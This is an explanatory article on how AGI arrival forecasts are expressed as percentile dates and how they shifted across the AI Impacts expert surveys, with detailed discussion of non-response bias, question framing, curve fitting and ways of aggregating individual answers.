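# How forecasts of AGI arrival dates change over time across percentiles

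## How an arrival forecast is stated

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do all, or nearly all, of the mental work that people do. In 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years remained until computers reached the intelligence of a human adult (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). Surveys of AI researchers, panels of forecasters, public forecasting websites and small research groups have asked similar questions many times since. Some have repeated the same question over several rounds, so their results can be compared to see how expectations have changed.

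Michie asked for a single number of years, which doesn't show how sure the respondent is. In 2011, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked people at a conference for the years by which they thought human-level machine intelligence had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Many forecasts since then have taken this form or a similar one.

### The cumulative curve

The three dates come from a cumulative curve, which gives the probability that the milestone will have arrived by each year. An arrival can't be undone, so the curve never falls. Suppose that in 2020 a forecaster holds the following (invented) view of some AI milestone.

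| By the end of | Probability that the milestone has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 4% |
| 2036 | 10% |
| 2040 | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2060 | 65% |
| 2080 | 80% |
| 2110 | 90% |

The 10th percentile date is the year in which the curve reaches 10%, here 2036. The 50th percentile date, or median, is 2050, so the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive by then. The 90th percentile date is 2110, which leaves a 10% chance that AGI arrives later or never. The forecaster's spread is the gap between the 10th and 90th percentile dates, here 74 years. Subtracting the curve's value in one year from its value in a later year gives the chance of arrival between them. This forecaster puts 30% on the ten years after 2040 and 10% on the thirty years after 2080.

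A forecaster can be asked for the probability that AGI will arrive by a given year (a fixed-years question) or for the year by which its arrival reaches a given probability (a fixed-probabilities question). In a literature review, the research group Epoch AI stated ten forecasts both ways, using fitted curves to fill in figures missing from the originals. One of the ten is Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which estimates when developers could afford as much computation as nature needed to produce intelligence. It gives an 8% chance of arrival by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Expressed as dates, the same forecast has a 10th percentile of 2031, a median of 2052 and a 90th percentile beyond 2100.

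### Why the late date lies so far out

In the invented forecast, the 10th percentile date comes 14 years before the median and the 90th comes 60 years after it. Real answers also tend to have a longer gap after the median than before it. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the raw answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median responses for one milestone were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%.

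Much of this asymmetry arises because the early date has to fall between today and the median, while nothing limits the late date. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, conducted in 2012 and 2013, people could choose any year from 2012 to 5000. The median answer for a 50% chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081, because extreme answers could only be late.

A toy model shows how strong the effect is. Suppose that in every year without an arrival, the chance of arrival in the next year is a constant p. The probability of arrival within t years is then 1 − (1 − p)^t. If p is about 3.4%, the curve reaches 10% after 3 years, 50% after 20, and 90% after 66. Many forecasters expect the yearly chance to rise for a while and then fall, but a long late tail doesn't depend on a constant chance or require special pessimism. Pessimism can lengthen the tail further. Epoch AI reads the very late dates in some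 models as futures in which AGI needs several breakthroughs that nobody has foreseen.

The lopsided shape also separates the median from the most likely year, which is where the curve climbs fastest. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario who is known for expecting AGI early. Kokotajlo published a distribution for when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, the 10th percentile is 2027, and the 90th percentile is after 2050. Ord worries that almost anyone who hears "four years" will take it to mean between three and five.

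In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, corrects articles in The Guardian, The Independent and other outlets that compared the group's old most likely year with a newer model output computed from median inputs. Some of the delay these articles reported came from the change of statistic.

### When some of the probability rests on "never"

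A cumulative curve may never reach 100%, because a forecaster may leave some chance that a catastrophe or a lasting ban prevents AGI altogether. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that AGI will ever arrive, the curve levels off at 80%, so the forecast has a 10th percentile date and a median but no 90th percentile date. If the chance were 40%, the forecast would have no median either.

*What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that assigning any probability to "never" makes the mean arrival date infinite or undefined. The median and other percentiles can still be finite, which is one reason to use them.

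Surveys have handled "never" answers in different ways, and the choice most affects the dates given for high probabilities. Müller and Bostrom offered a box marked "never" beside each question. Only 1.2% of respondents ticked it for the year of a 10% chance and 4.1% for a 50% chance, but 16.5% did for a 90% chance. The published averages exclude these answers, so the median 90% date of 2075 describes only those who named a year. Counting "never" as later than every date would have moved the median to about the 60th percentile of the named years, probably some way past 2075.

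Other forecasts give the probability that AGI arrives at all, and then dates that assume it does. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a repeated survey, how likely it is that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year they would agree if so. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median probability of 80% and, assuming the panel does agree by then, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. If one person held all these views, their unconditional chance of arrival would be 40% by 2050 (half of 80%) and 60% by 2065. Their unconditional median would fall between those years, and they would have no 90% date before 2100. This conversion is rough because the published figures are medians of many people's separate answers. A headline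 of "AGI by 2050" would leave out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree before 2100.

### Dates and distances

The distance of a forecast is the number of years between the day it is made and the percentile date. A median of 2050 is 30 years away when stated in 2020 and 24 years away when stated in 2026, so the distance has shrunk by six years although the calendar date is the same.

The opposite pattern also occurs, in which the distance stays fixed and the date moves a year later every year. Müller and Bostrom remark that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made. A forecaster with that habit would say 2045 in 2020 and 2051 in 2026. Calling either forecaster "unchanged" is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies whether the date or the distance is meant. What such a pattern reveals about the forecaster's reasoning depends on what happened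 between the forecasts. Some surveys ask respondents for a calendar year and others for a number of years from now, and converting between the two requires the date of the survey.

### Three things that all get called uncertainty

An aggregate forecast, the single distribution that stands for a group, does not show whether its members were each uncertain or disagreed with one another. Suppose ten forecasters all hold the invented curve from 2020, so that each has a spread of 74 years and they agree completely. Suppose ten others are each certain of a single year, and their years scatter along the same curve, with one at 2036, several in the 2040s and another at 2110. Averaging the probabilities within either group gives nearly the same aggregate forecast.

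Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, separated the two sources of variation. One of their questions asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, and each expert gave a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. The middle half of the experts' medians ran from 9% to 30%, which measures disagreement. The median 25th percentile was 9% and the median 75th was 28%, which indicates how wide an individual expert's own range tended to be. To compare the two directly, the researchers fitted a distribution to each expert's answers, pooled the distributions and used a standard identity:

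total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

On the work-hours question, the experts' individual uncertainty made up 53% of the total variation and disagreement between them made up 47%. Across all the questions that allowed the comparison, the split was 49% to 51%. These shares depend somewhat on the fitted tails, because nobody asked the experts about their extremes. Still, a range based only on individual uncertainty, or only on the spread of the experts' medians, would miss about half of the variation.

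Individual forecasters' uncertainty and the disagreement between them are also not interchangeable. Rich and Tracy, economists who studied the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, found that the two showed little tendency to move together. Forecasters with similar medians may each be very unsure.

Sampling error is how far the average answer of the people surveyed may lie from the average the whole population would have given. Quadrupling the number of respondents roughly halves it. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 738 AI researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, and drew a 95% confidence band around each year's average curve. They note in the caption that the 2023 band is thinner because the sample was larger, and that respondents' predictions had not converged. Adamczewski points out that a band wide enough to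 hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire plot.

### What counts as arrival

An arrival date means little without a definition of the milestone. The surveys by Grace and colleagues use two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Both also concern feasibility, so a capability would count even if nobody had put it to use yet.

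Müller and Bostrom had earlier used HLMI to mean a less capable machine, one that could carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The later definition changes "most" to "every" and also requires the machine to be cheaper than human workers.

AGI has no settled definition. For its 2026 question, the Forecasting Research Institute required a commercially available system. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. In a footnote to its summary, the institute instead describes the threshold as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The AI Futures Project uses AGI to mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually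 all cognitive tasks. TED-AI is the milestone in Kokotajlo's distribution above.

A harder definition gives later dates because any system that meets it also meets the easier one, so the harder milestone cannot come first. A consistent forecaster therefore considers the harder milestone no more likely than the easier one to arrive by any given year. In April 2025, Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, put his median for a superhuman AI coder at 2030 and his median for AGI at 2031.

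But definitions can't always be ranked from easy to hard. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the definition on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, because its robotics requirement could make it harder to meet than doing remote jobs, while its lack of any test of long, self-directed work could make it easier. Respondents have also consistently put the median for FAOL more than sixty years after the median for HLMI, although machines that could do every task would seem able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know why, and the wording or order of the questions may be responsible, so the gap is poor evidence of how much longer a harder milestone takes.

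### One forecast in two rounds

Suppose the forecaster from 2020 answers again in 2026, about the same milestone under the same definition. These numbers too are invented.

| | Stated in 2020 | Stated in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile date | 2036 (16 years ahead) | 2030 (4 years ahead) |
| Median | 2050 (30 years ahead) | 2050 (24 years ahead) |
| 90th percentile date | 2110 (90 years ahead) | 2110 (84 years ahead) |
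| Spread | 74 years | 80 years |

Between 2020 and 2026, the forecaster's median date stayed the same, but the chance they gave to arrival by 2030 rose from 4% to 10%, with only four years now left to prepare. The late date also stayed the same, so the spread grew. Adamczewski recommends reporting at least two points on the curve, such as the 20% and 80% dates, whenever there is room for more than one number. Even those two dates might miss this change if it were confined to the earliest part of the curve.

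## Surveys of AI researchers, 2012 to 2024

### Four groups of experts, 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire to attendees of conferences on AGI and of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people they approached, 170 replied. The median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

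These dates depend on the mix of groups surveyed. Attendees of the AGI conferences made up 72 of the 170 respondents. Their median date for a 50% chance was 2040, while the medians of the other groups fell between 2048 and 2050. People who attend a conference on AGI probably take the prospect more seriously than most AI researchers do. About two thirds of the attendees approached replied, compared with 29 of the 100 most-cited authors. With fewer attendees in the sample, the combined median would have been several years later.

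The next survey covered here, from 2016, gave a median of 2061. It used the later, harder definition of HLMI and sampled a different population. Its organisers also averaged whole probability curves, whereas Müller and Bostrom took the median answer. Any of these differences could have moved the date, so the 2061 median doesn't mean that researchers had lost confidence. The 2012–13 figures are best kept separate from the series that follows.

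### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The project invites every author it can reach who has recently published at certain leading AI research venues. The first two rounds covered two venues, which in 2022 were the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The number of respondents rose from 352 in 2016 to 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

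Recruitment for the 2023 survey is the best documented. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team collected the names of people who had published at the six venues in 2022 and found email addresses for 20,066 of them (92%). It then drew two random pilot groups of 1,003 people each and offered payment to only one. After comparing the response rates, the team decided to pay every participant $50, as a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity. About 1,600 emails bounced, and 15% of the 18,459 people with working addresses answered at least one question.

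In the 2023 survey, respondents were randomly assigned to forecast either HLMI (1,714 people) or FAOL (774). Half the respondents answered fixed-years questions and half answered fixed-probabilities questions, because the form of the question affects the answer. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three pairs, then averaged the curves.

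The HLMI question, unlike the FAOL question, included the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents were therefore supposed to leave out the possibility that a war or a worldwide ban might halt AI research. Without this assumption, the forecast HLMI dates would presumably be somewhat later.

AI Impacts has kept nearly all its survey questions the same since 2016, apart from additions and small edits to keep the task descriptions accurate. This makes the series more useful for tracking change than separate surveys would be, even when a question is poor. If the wording makes answers too late by a similar amount each time, the dates will be wrong, but the change between surveys may still be informative.

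### The dates in 2016, 2022 and 2023

The table gives the years in which each round's combined curve reaches 10% and 50%. A dash marks a date that Grace and colleagues omit from their comparison of the rounds.

| Round | Respondents | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | – | 2061 | – | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | – | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

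Their main results report these two points on the curves but no 90% dates, so the median is the latest point that can be compared across rounds. AI Impacts has released the anonymised 2023 answers, from which anyone can calculate later points on that year's curve.

Between 2016 and 2022, the median forecast date for HLMI hardly changed, but the time remaining until that date fell from 45 years to 37. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, AI Impacts' early summary of the second round, described the forecast as about eight years shorter. It gave the 2022 median as 2059, one year earlier than the figure in the later paper.

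Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The surveys were about 14 months apart, with the first ending in early August 2022 and the second taking place in October 2023. The 10% date moved only two years earlier, from 2029 to 2027, but it had been just seven years away in 2022 and had little room to move. The gap between the 10% date and the median therefore narrowed from 31 years to 20.

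The median for FAOL, by contrast, moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by 2023. These swings are less dramatic than they look, because the dates are a century or more away and depend heavily on how the fitted curves behave beyond the years that respondents considered. In 2023 the 10% dates for HLMI and FAOL were only ten years apart, while the medians were 69 years apart, so most of the puzzling gap between the two milestones is in the middle and later parts of the curves.

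The HLMI and FAOL questions both included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a deployment requirement in the FAOL question cannot explain that gap. Policy writers have sometimes attributed the gap to such a requirement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), for example, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If some respondents considered deployment anyway, they departed from the instruction.

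Grace and colleagues also estimated the arrival of human-level AI indirectly. They asked researchers how far their area had come towards human-level performance since they began working in it, then projected the same pace forward. If a researcher thought their area had covered a third of the distance in ten years, the projection would be 20 more years. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years that respondents gave when asked directly about HLMI and far below the 93 years they gave for FAOL.

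This agreement lends some support to the HLMI figure, but the projection concerns one area at a time, and HLMI would not arrive until the slowest area reached human level. On the other hand, the projection assumes a steady pace, while most respondents thought progress had been speeding up.

### How solid the shift from 2022 to 2023 is

A 13-year change between two samples could in principle be due to chance. To check, Grace and colleagues compared the people in each round who had received fixed-probabilities questions, which asked them directly for the time at which the chance would reach 50%. They used Yuen's test, which compares the averages of two groups after dropping a share of the highest and lowest answers, so that a few very late dates don't dominate the averages.

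If researchers' expectations had not changed, a difference this large would appear by chance in roughly one pair of samples in 10,000 for HLMI (p = .0001) and about one in 200 for FAOL (p = .0052). Sampling chance is therefore a poor explanation for either shift.

The tests can't rule out that the two rounds reached different kinds of people. The most obvious difference, the move from two venues to six, probably accounts for little of the change. Researchers who publish at new venues such as AAAI or IJCAI might already have expected earlier dates, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four new venues and the two original ones held similar opinions.

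The form of the question doesn't explain the shorter forecasts in 2023 either. Respondents give later dates when asked fixed-years questions than when asked fixed-probabilities questions. In 2023, the half asked fixed-years questions put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, twice as far as the other half did, but still closer than the 37 years that both halves combined gave in 2022.

The reasons researchers changed their minds are harder to establish. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two rounds. In 2023, two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI were published, and governments made their first serious moves to regulate it. Respondents may have been reacting to what the new systems could do, to the attention they received, or to colleagues who had begun to speak more openly about short timelines.

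In each round, AI Impacts asked researchers whether progress in their area had been faster in the first or the second half of their time working in it. The share choosing the second half was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. This majority was largest in 2016, when the HLMI median was at its latest, which counts against the idea that researchers moved their dates earlier simply because they saw their own areas accelerate. If experience of progress did drive the shift, it may have been experience of language models in general more than of the respondents' own specialties.

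### Forecasts for single tasks and jobs

The survey also covers narrower milestones, many of them close enough that the forecasts can soon be checked. The 2023 survey included 39 tasks, such as folding laundry, building a payment-processing website from scratch and writing a song that could pass for a new one by a particular hit artist. Each respondent considered four tasks, which gave about 250 forecasts per task. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get an AI system to do it within a year of deciding to try. For 33 of the 39 tasks, the combined forecast gave at least a 50% chance of feasibility within ten years.

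Thirty-two of the tasks had appeared in identical form in 2022. The median date moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11. The average shift was 1.0 year earlier, with a standard deviation of 2.0 years. For example, the date for writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved earlier, to around 2030, less than half as far away as it had been the year before.

The average shift of one year is much smaller than the 13-year shift for HLMI, partly because a task already expected within five or ten years cannot move 13 years earlier. More than a year also passed between the rounds, so keeping every task the same number of years away would have moved every date later. Moving the dates one year earlier therefore meant shortening the expected wait by more than two years on average, a sizeable change for tasks expected so soon.

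Compared with the 2016 survey, however, the 2023 forecasts were later for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare, and earlier for only three. Researchers in 2023 still expected AI to match people at everything sooner than researchers in 2016 had.

The later dates may partly reflect near-term tasks that took longer than earlier respondents expected. If respondents in 2016 had expected a task to become feasible by 2021, a respondent in 2023 who thinks no AI can do it yet has to name a later year, however optimistic they are about AI in general.

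The later dates may also reflect respondents who hadn't kept up. AI Impacts left tasks on the list even if it believed AI could already do them, and a researcher in one specialty won't always know the state of the art in another. If respondents put a task a few years off when AI could already do it, its date would have moved later for no good reason. The count of 15 out of 18 can't distinguish between these two explanations, but it is a reason not to treat the 2023 round as a general turn towards earlier dates relative to 2016.

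Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines would be able to do the work of a truck driver, a surgeon, a retail salesperson and an AI researcher. All four dates moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the AI researcher's by about 25 years. The 2023 dates for the other three occupations were still later than those given in 2016, while the AI researcher's was earlier.

### New samples and missing answers

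AI Impacts draws a new sample for each round of the survey and does not track individuals between rounds, though some people may have answered more than once. The 13-year shift is therefore a difference between the researchers who answered in 2022 and those who answered in 2023. It doesn't show how many people changed their minds, or whether a typical researcher moved by 13 years or a minority moved much further.

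Each survey invites people who published recently, so the group surveyed also changes as newcomers join and others stop publishing. If people who entered AI research during the boom in language models expected HLMI sooner than those they replaced, the combined forecast would move earlier even if nobody revised their own. Fourteen months is a short time for turnover to produce a change this large, but turnover could have contributed more over the six years from 2016 to 2022.

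A separate survey in 2019 made the one attempt to follow the same people, by including some of the 2016 respondents. A member of its team pointed this out in a forum discussion of the second round, *2022 ai expert survey results*. The returning respondents received exactly the question they had answered in 2016, although the team had reworded many of the questions for everyone else.

A more common complaint concerns non-respondents. When the 2023 results from Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) appeared on the same group of forums, a commenter called lilly objected to relying on a survey with a 15% response rate. Lilly argued that many AI researchers are not very worried about AI, and that such people may have been less likely to open the survey and would have answered it differently if they had. Lilly acknowledged that the organisers had tried to reduce the problem.

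Having 2,778 respondents makes the sampling error small, but it doesn't correct for differences between those who answered and the 85% who didn't. If half of the respondents expected HLMI before a certain year and every non-respondent expected it later, only about 7.5% of all the people invited would expect it before that year. This is an extreme case, since non-respondents surely don't all agree, but it shows how much non-response could skew the results of even a large survey.

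Grace answered the criticism in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, arguing in part that a 15% response rate is not unusual. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was nearer 10%. A later survey of AI researchers that recruited in a similar way had a 4% response rate. These comparisons show that AI Impacts recruited competently, but the answers could still be biased, since other surveys with low response rates may be biased too.

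The stronger part of the reply is that the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so most recipients had little reason to accept or decline because of their views on risk. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. If the subject matter had been driving unconcerned researchers away, more of them would probably have left when they reached the questions about human extinction.

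Grace also accepts that people who work on AI safety were probably especially keen to respond. But only about 10% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so people who work on AI safety probably made up no more than roughly a tenth of the sample. Those who had thought little or very little about the subject gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as everyone else.

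This last comparison is strong evidence about lilly's question of whether worried people inflated the risk estimates, but weaker evidence about arrival dates. Someone can expect HLMI soon without fearing it, and researchers excited about fast progress might be just as eager to take a survey on the future of AI as frightened ones. Grace's check on people with little prior interest would be more relevant to arrival dates if it compared their HLMI forecasts.

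The most useful evidence on whether selection bias affected the forecast dates comes from the 2023 survey. After the 2022 round, an organiser had conceded in the forum discussion that there were no data on selection bias and no obvious way to measure it. In 2023 the team collected public information about a large number of non-respondents and compared them with respondents. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and in aggregate they expected HLMI earlier. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the combined date earlier, whereas critics usually suspect that correcting for selection bias would make it later.

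Other groups were also underrepresented. Women, who made up about a tenth of the people invited, took part at about two thirds of the average rate. Authors whose work had more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average, which matters to anyone who gives extra weight to senior researchers. Seniority made little difference to opinions about the chance of an extremely bad outcome, but that finding, too, is about risk, not dates.

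Demographic checks can only detect biases that correlate with visible traits such as nationality, sex or seniority. A researcher who ignores the survey because they think all talk of human-level AI is silly has much the same visible traits as a colleague who answers it. Grace knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions, and mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that such people might make up 10% of non-respondents, a figure Grace considers too high. Even 10% of non-respondents would be more than 1,500 people, over half the number who answered. If nearly all of them expected HLMI to be very distant, including them could move the combined median by some years, but it could not turn a forecast of a few decades into a consensus that HLMI will never come.

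Non-response bias affects the dates themselves more than the change between rounds. If sceptics stayed away to the same degree in 2022 and 2023, both medians are too early, but much of the difference between them remains. Non-response could explain the whole 13-year shift only if the mix of people willing to answer changed sharply in 14 months. Some change in the mix is likely, because the launch of ChatGPT could have drawn in more enthusiasts and AI Impacts has varied its payments and other details of recruitment over the years. A change large enough to explain the whole shift seems unlikely, particularly as respondents from the old and new venues gave similar answers.

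The direction of the 2023 shift therefore deserves more trust than its exact size, and its size deserves more trust than the forecast year of 2047. Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable.

### The 2024 round

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and posted the full report in September 2026. The announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that expectations had moved earlier again. It gives no date for HLMI or FAOL, so it doesn't show how large the change was, and the table above stops at 2023. The announcement also describes the 2024 survey as the largest of AI researchers at the time, which cannot be right, because AI Impacts' 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.

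Todd (2026) argues in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that almost nobody foresaw how fast AI would progress in mathematics, citing the round's median forecast of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in the subject.

The report's long delay affected how people understood expert opinion in the meantime. As late as April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* presented the 2047 median as the result of the most recent large survey of experts, though the answers behind it were by then two and a half years old. The 2024 answers were 21 months old when they were published, and they predated all the AI systems released in 2025 and 2026.

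## How the 2023 survey turned individual answers into one curve

Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers in the 2023 survey, then averaged the curves. The year 2047 comes from that average curve, which respondents never saw, and no survey question mentioned that year. In December 2024, Adamczewski reanalyzed the raw answers, varying the fitting and the averaging to find out how much each mattered.

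### Cleaning the answers

Respondents typed their answers into text boxes, and some made no sense. Grace and colleagues removed 555 answers that gave a lower probability of arrival by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. They removed another 117 in which the three probabilities added up to 100, from people who had also given falling probabilities elsewhere. These people probably thought they had to divide 100% among the dates. Including incomplete and non-numerical answers, the team removed about 8% of the 17,793 answers about milestones. If someone typed "2033" instead of a number of years, the team changed it to 10.

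The analysis counted an answer of "never" as 100 million years. Very few people seem to have given that answer. In Adamczewski's tables, the mean wait for a 90% chance of HLMI is about 457,000 years, which matches four "never" answers among the 875 people who received that form of the question. The answer was far more common in Müller and Bostrom's survey, which offered a "never" box. The difference may be partly because the 2023 survey had no such box, though the two surveys also reached different people.

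### Two ways of asking

Each person received either fixed-probabilities or fixed-years questions throughout the survey. These are the median raw answers for HLMI.

| Fixed probabilities: years until the chance reaches | Median answer | Fixed years: chance of arrival within | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years | 10% |
| 50% | 20 years | 20 years | 30% |
| 90% | 50 years | 40 years | 50% |

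No single forecaster could hold both groups' views, because the first group put the chance of HLMI within 20 years at 50% and the second put it at 30%. A curve through the second group's 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40 years, and then the first group's 90% at 50 years, would rise 20 percentage points in two decades and then 40 in the next decade.

The difference remains in the curves that Grace and colleagues fitted, where the 50% date is 17 years away for fixed-probabilities questions and 34 years away for fixed-years questions. Respondents received one form or the other at random, so the difference must come almost entirely from the form of the question. The gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The published figure of 24 years combines the two groups, and it would change if AI Impacts gave one form to more people than the other.

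The same effect appeared in the 2016 and 2022 rounds, and it isn't limited to HLMI. Adamczewski notes that the median fixed-years respondent gave a 50% chance that the job of retail salesperson would be automated by 2043. About 85% of the fixed-probabilities respondents put the 50% chance at 2043 or earlier.

The survey doesn't show the cause. People given three years may avoid extreme probabilities for any of them, while people asked to supply a year may choose small round numbers. The survey also doesn't show which form of the question produces better forecasts, so there is no good reason to treat either 17 or 34 years as the researchers' real opinion.

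### Fitting a curve to three points

An answer of "20 years for a 50% chance" can't be averaged directly with "30% within 20 years". A full curve for each person solves this, because every curve gives a probability of arrival by each year. It also makes rounds easier to compare, since "within 20 years" meant 2042 in the 2022 survey and 2043 in the 2023 survey. Even within one round, the fixed-years questions used 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI but 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL. An earlier survey had used 40 by mistake, and AI Impacts kept it so that the rounds would match.

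Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, in which the probability of arrival within t years is

F(t) = [1 / (Γ(k) θ^k)] × ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx, with the integral running from 0 to t.

Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. The scale θ stretches or squeezes the curve along the time axis. The shape k determines how the chance of arrival in the next year, given no arrival so far, changes over time. That chance stays constant if k is 1, starts near zero and climbs if k is above 1, and starts high and falls if k is below 1.

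A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so two points determine it, and it will pass through a third only by chance. The median fixed-probabilities answers for HLMI happen to nearly fit one. The gamma curve through 50% at 20 years and 90% at 50 years reaches 10% after about five and a half years, close to the median answer of 5.

Suppose instead that someone gives 5 years for a 10% chance, 10 years for 50% and 100 years for 90%. This person thinks HLMI will probably come soon but could take a very long time if the current approach fails. A gamma curve through the first two points reaches 90% after only 18 years, rather than 100, and leaves less than one chance in a trillion of a wait longer than 100 years. A gamma curve through the last two points reaches 10% within about a month, rather than 5 years.

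### Why squared error gives up the 10% or 90% point

If no curve passes through all three points, the analyst needs a rule, called a loss function, for choosing the best fit. Grace and colleagues chose the curve with the smallest squared error, Σ(p − q)², where p is the probability the person gave at each point and q is the fitted curve's height there.

For the invented person, the curve through the first two points misses only at 100 years, where it is at almost exactly 100% instead of 90%. Its squared error is 0.1², or 0.01. The curve through the last two points is at about 40% instead of 10% at 5 years, so its squared error is about 0.09. The first curve therefore has the smaller squared error, even though it reaches 90% about 82 years too soon.

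A probability can't exceed 100%, so a curve that rises too early can overshoot the 90% point by at most 10 percentage points and add at most 0.01 to the squared error, however many years too soon it rises. The same limit applies to a curve that stays too low at the 10% point. A miss at the 50% point can add as much as 0.25. In the badly fitted answers that Adamczewski displays, the worst-fitted point is always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98% for the same date, which multiplies the odds of arrival by 777.

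He recommends log loss instead:

−Σ[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)].

When p is 0.9 and q approaches 1, the last term grows without limit. For the invented person, the first curve's miss at 100 years would contribute about 3.1 to the log loss, compared with 0.33 for a perfect match. Minimising log loss would therefore produce a compromise among the three points.

Adamczewski informally estimates that squared error produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers. Yet the combined curve hardly changed when he switched to log loss, or when he replaced the gamma with other standard distributions or with "flexible" curves of his own design that pass through all three points exactly. He writes that he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small.

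The fitting step matters least of any in the procedure, partly because averaging shrinks its errors. If 15% of the individual curves were all 10 percentage points too high in the same year, the average would be only 1.5 percentage points too high. Some curves are also too low at the 10% point while others are too high at the 90% point, so the errors partly cancel. These effects don't fully explain the result, because a curve can be off by more than 10 percentage points between the three points and beyond the last one.

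### Averaging probabilities or taking the median

How the individual curves are combined matters much more. In every year, Grace and colleagues took the ordinary average of everyone's probabilities. A few enormous answers make it useless to average the years at which people's curves reach 50% instead. The mean raw answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, although the median was 20.

Adamczewski instead took the median, the middle person's probability in each year. Taking the middle person's year at each probability gives the same curve. An invented example with three people shows how the median and the average differ.

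| Years ahead | Ana | Ben | Carla | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 5% | 0% | 20% | 5% |
| 20 | 80% | 20% | 2% | 34% | 20% |
| 30 | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 | 95% | 80% | 20% | 65% | 80% |
| 80 | 99% | 96% | 45% | 80% | 96% |

Both methods put the 50% date 30 years away. The average takes 70 years to climb from 20% to 80%, while the median takes 20 years. Ana's high early probabilities raise the average early on, and Carla's low ones lower it later. The median is Ben's curve, so it reflects his uncertainty but not the disagreement among the three.

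The survey data show the same pattern. Adamczewski found that for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations in the survey, the median starts below the average, later overtakes it and always gives the more confident forecast.

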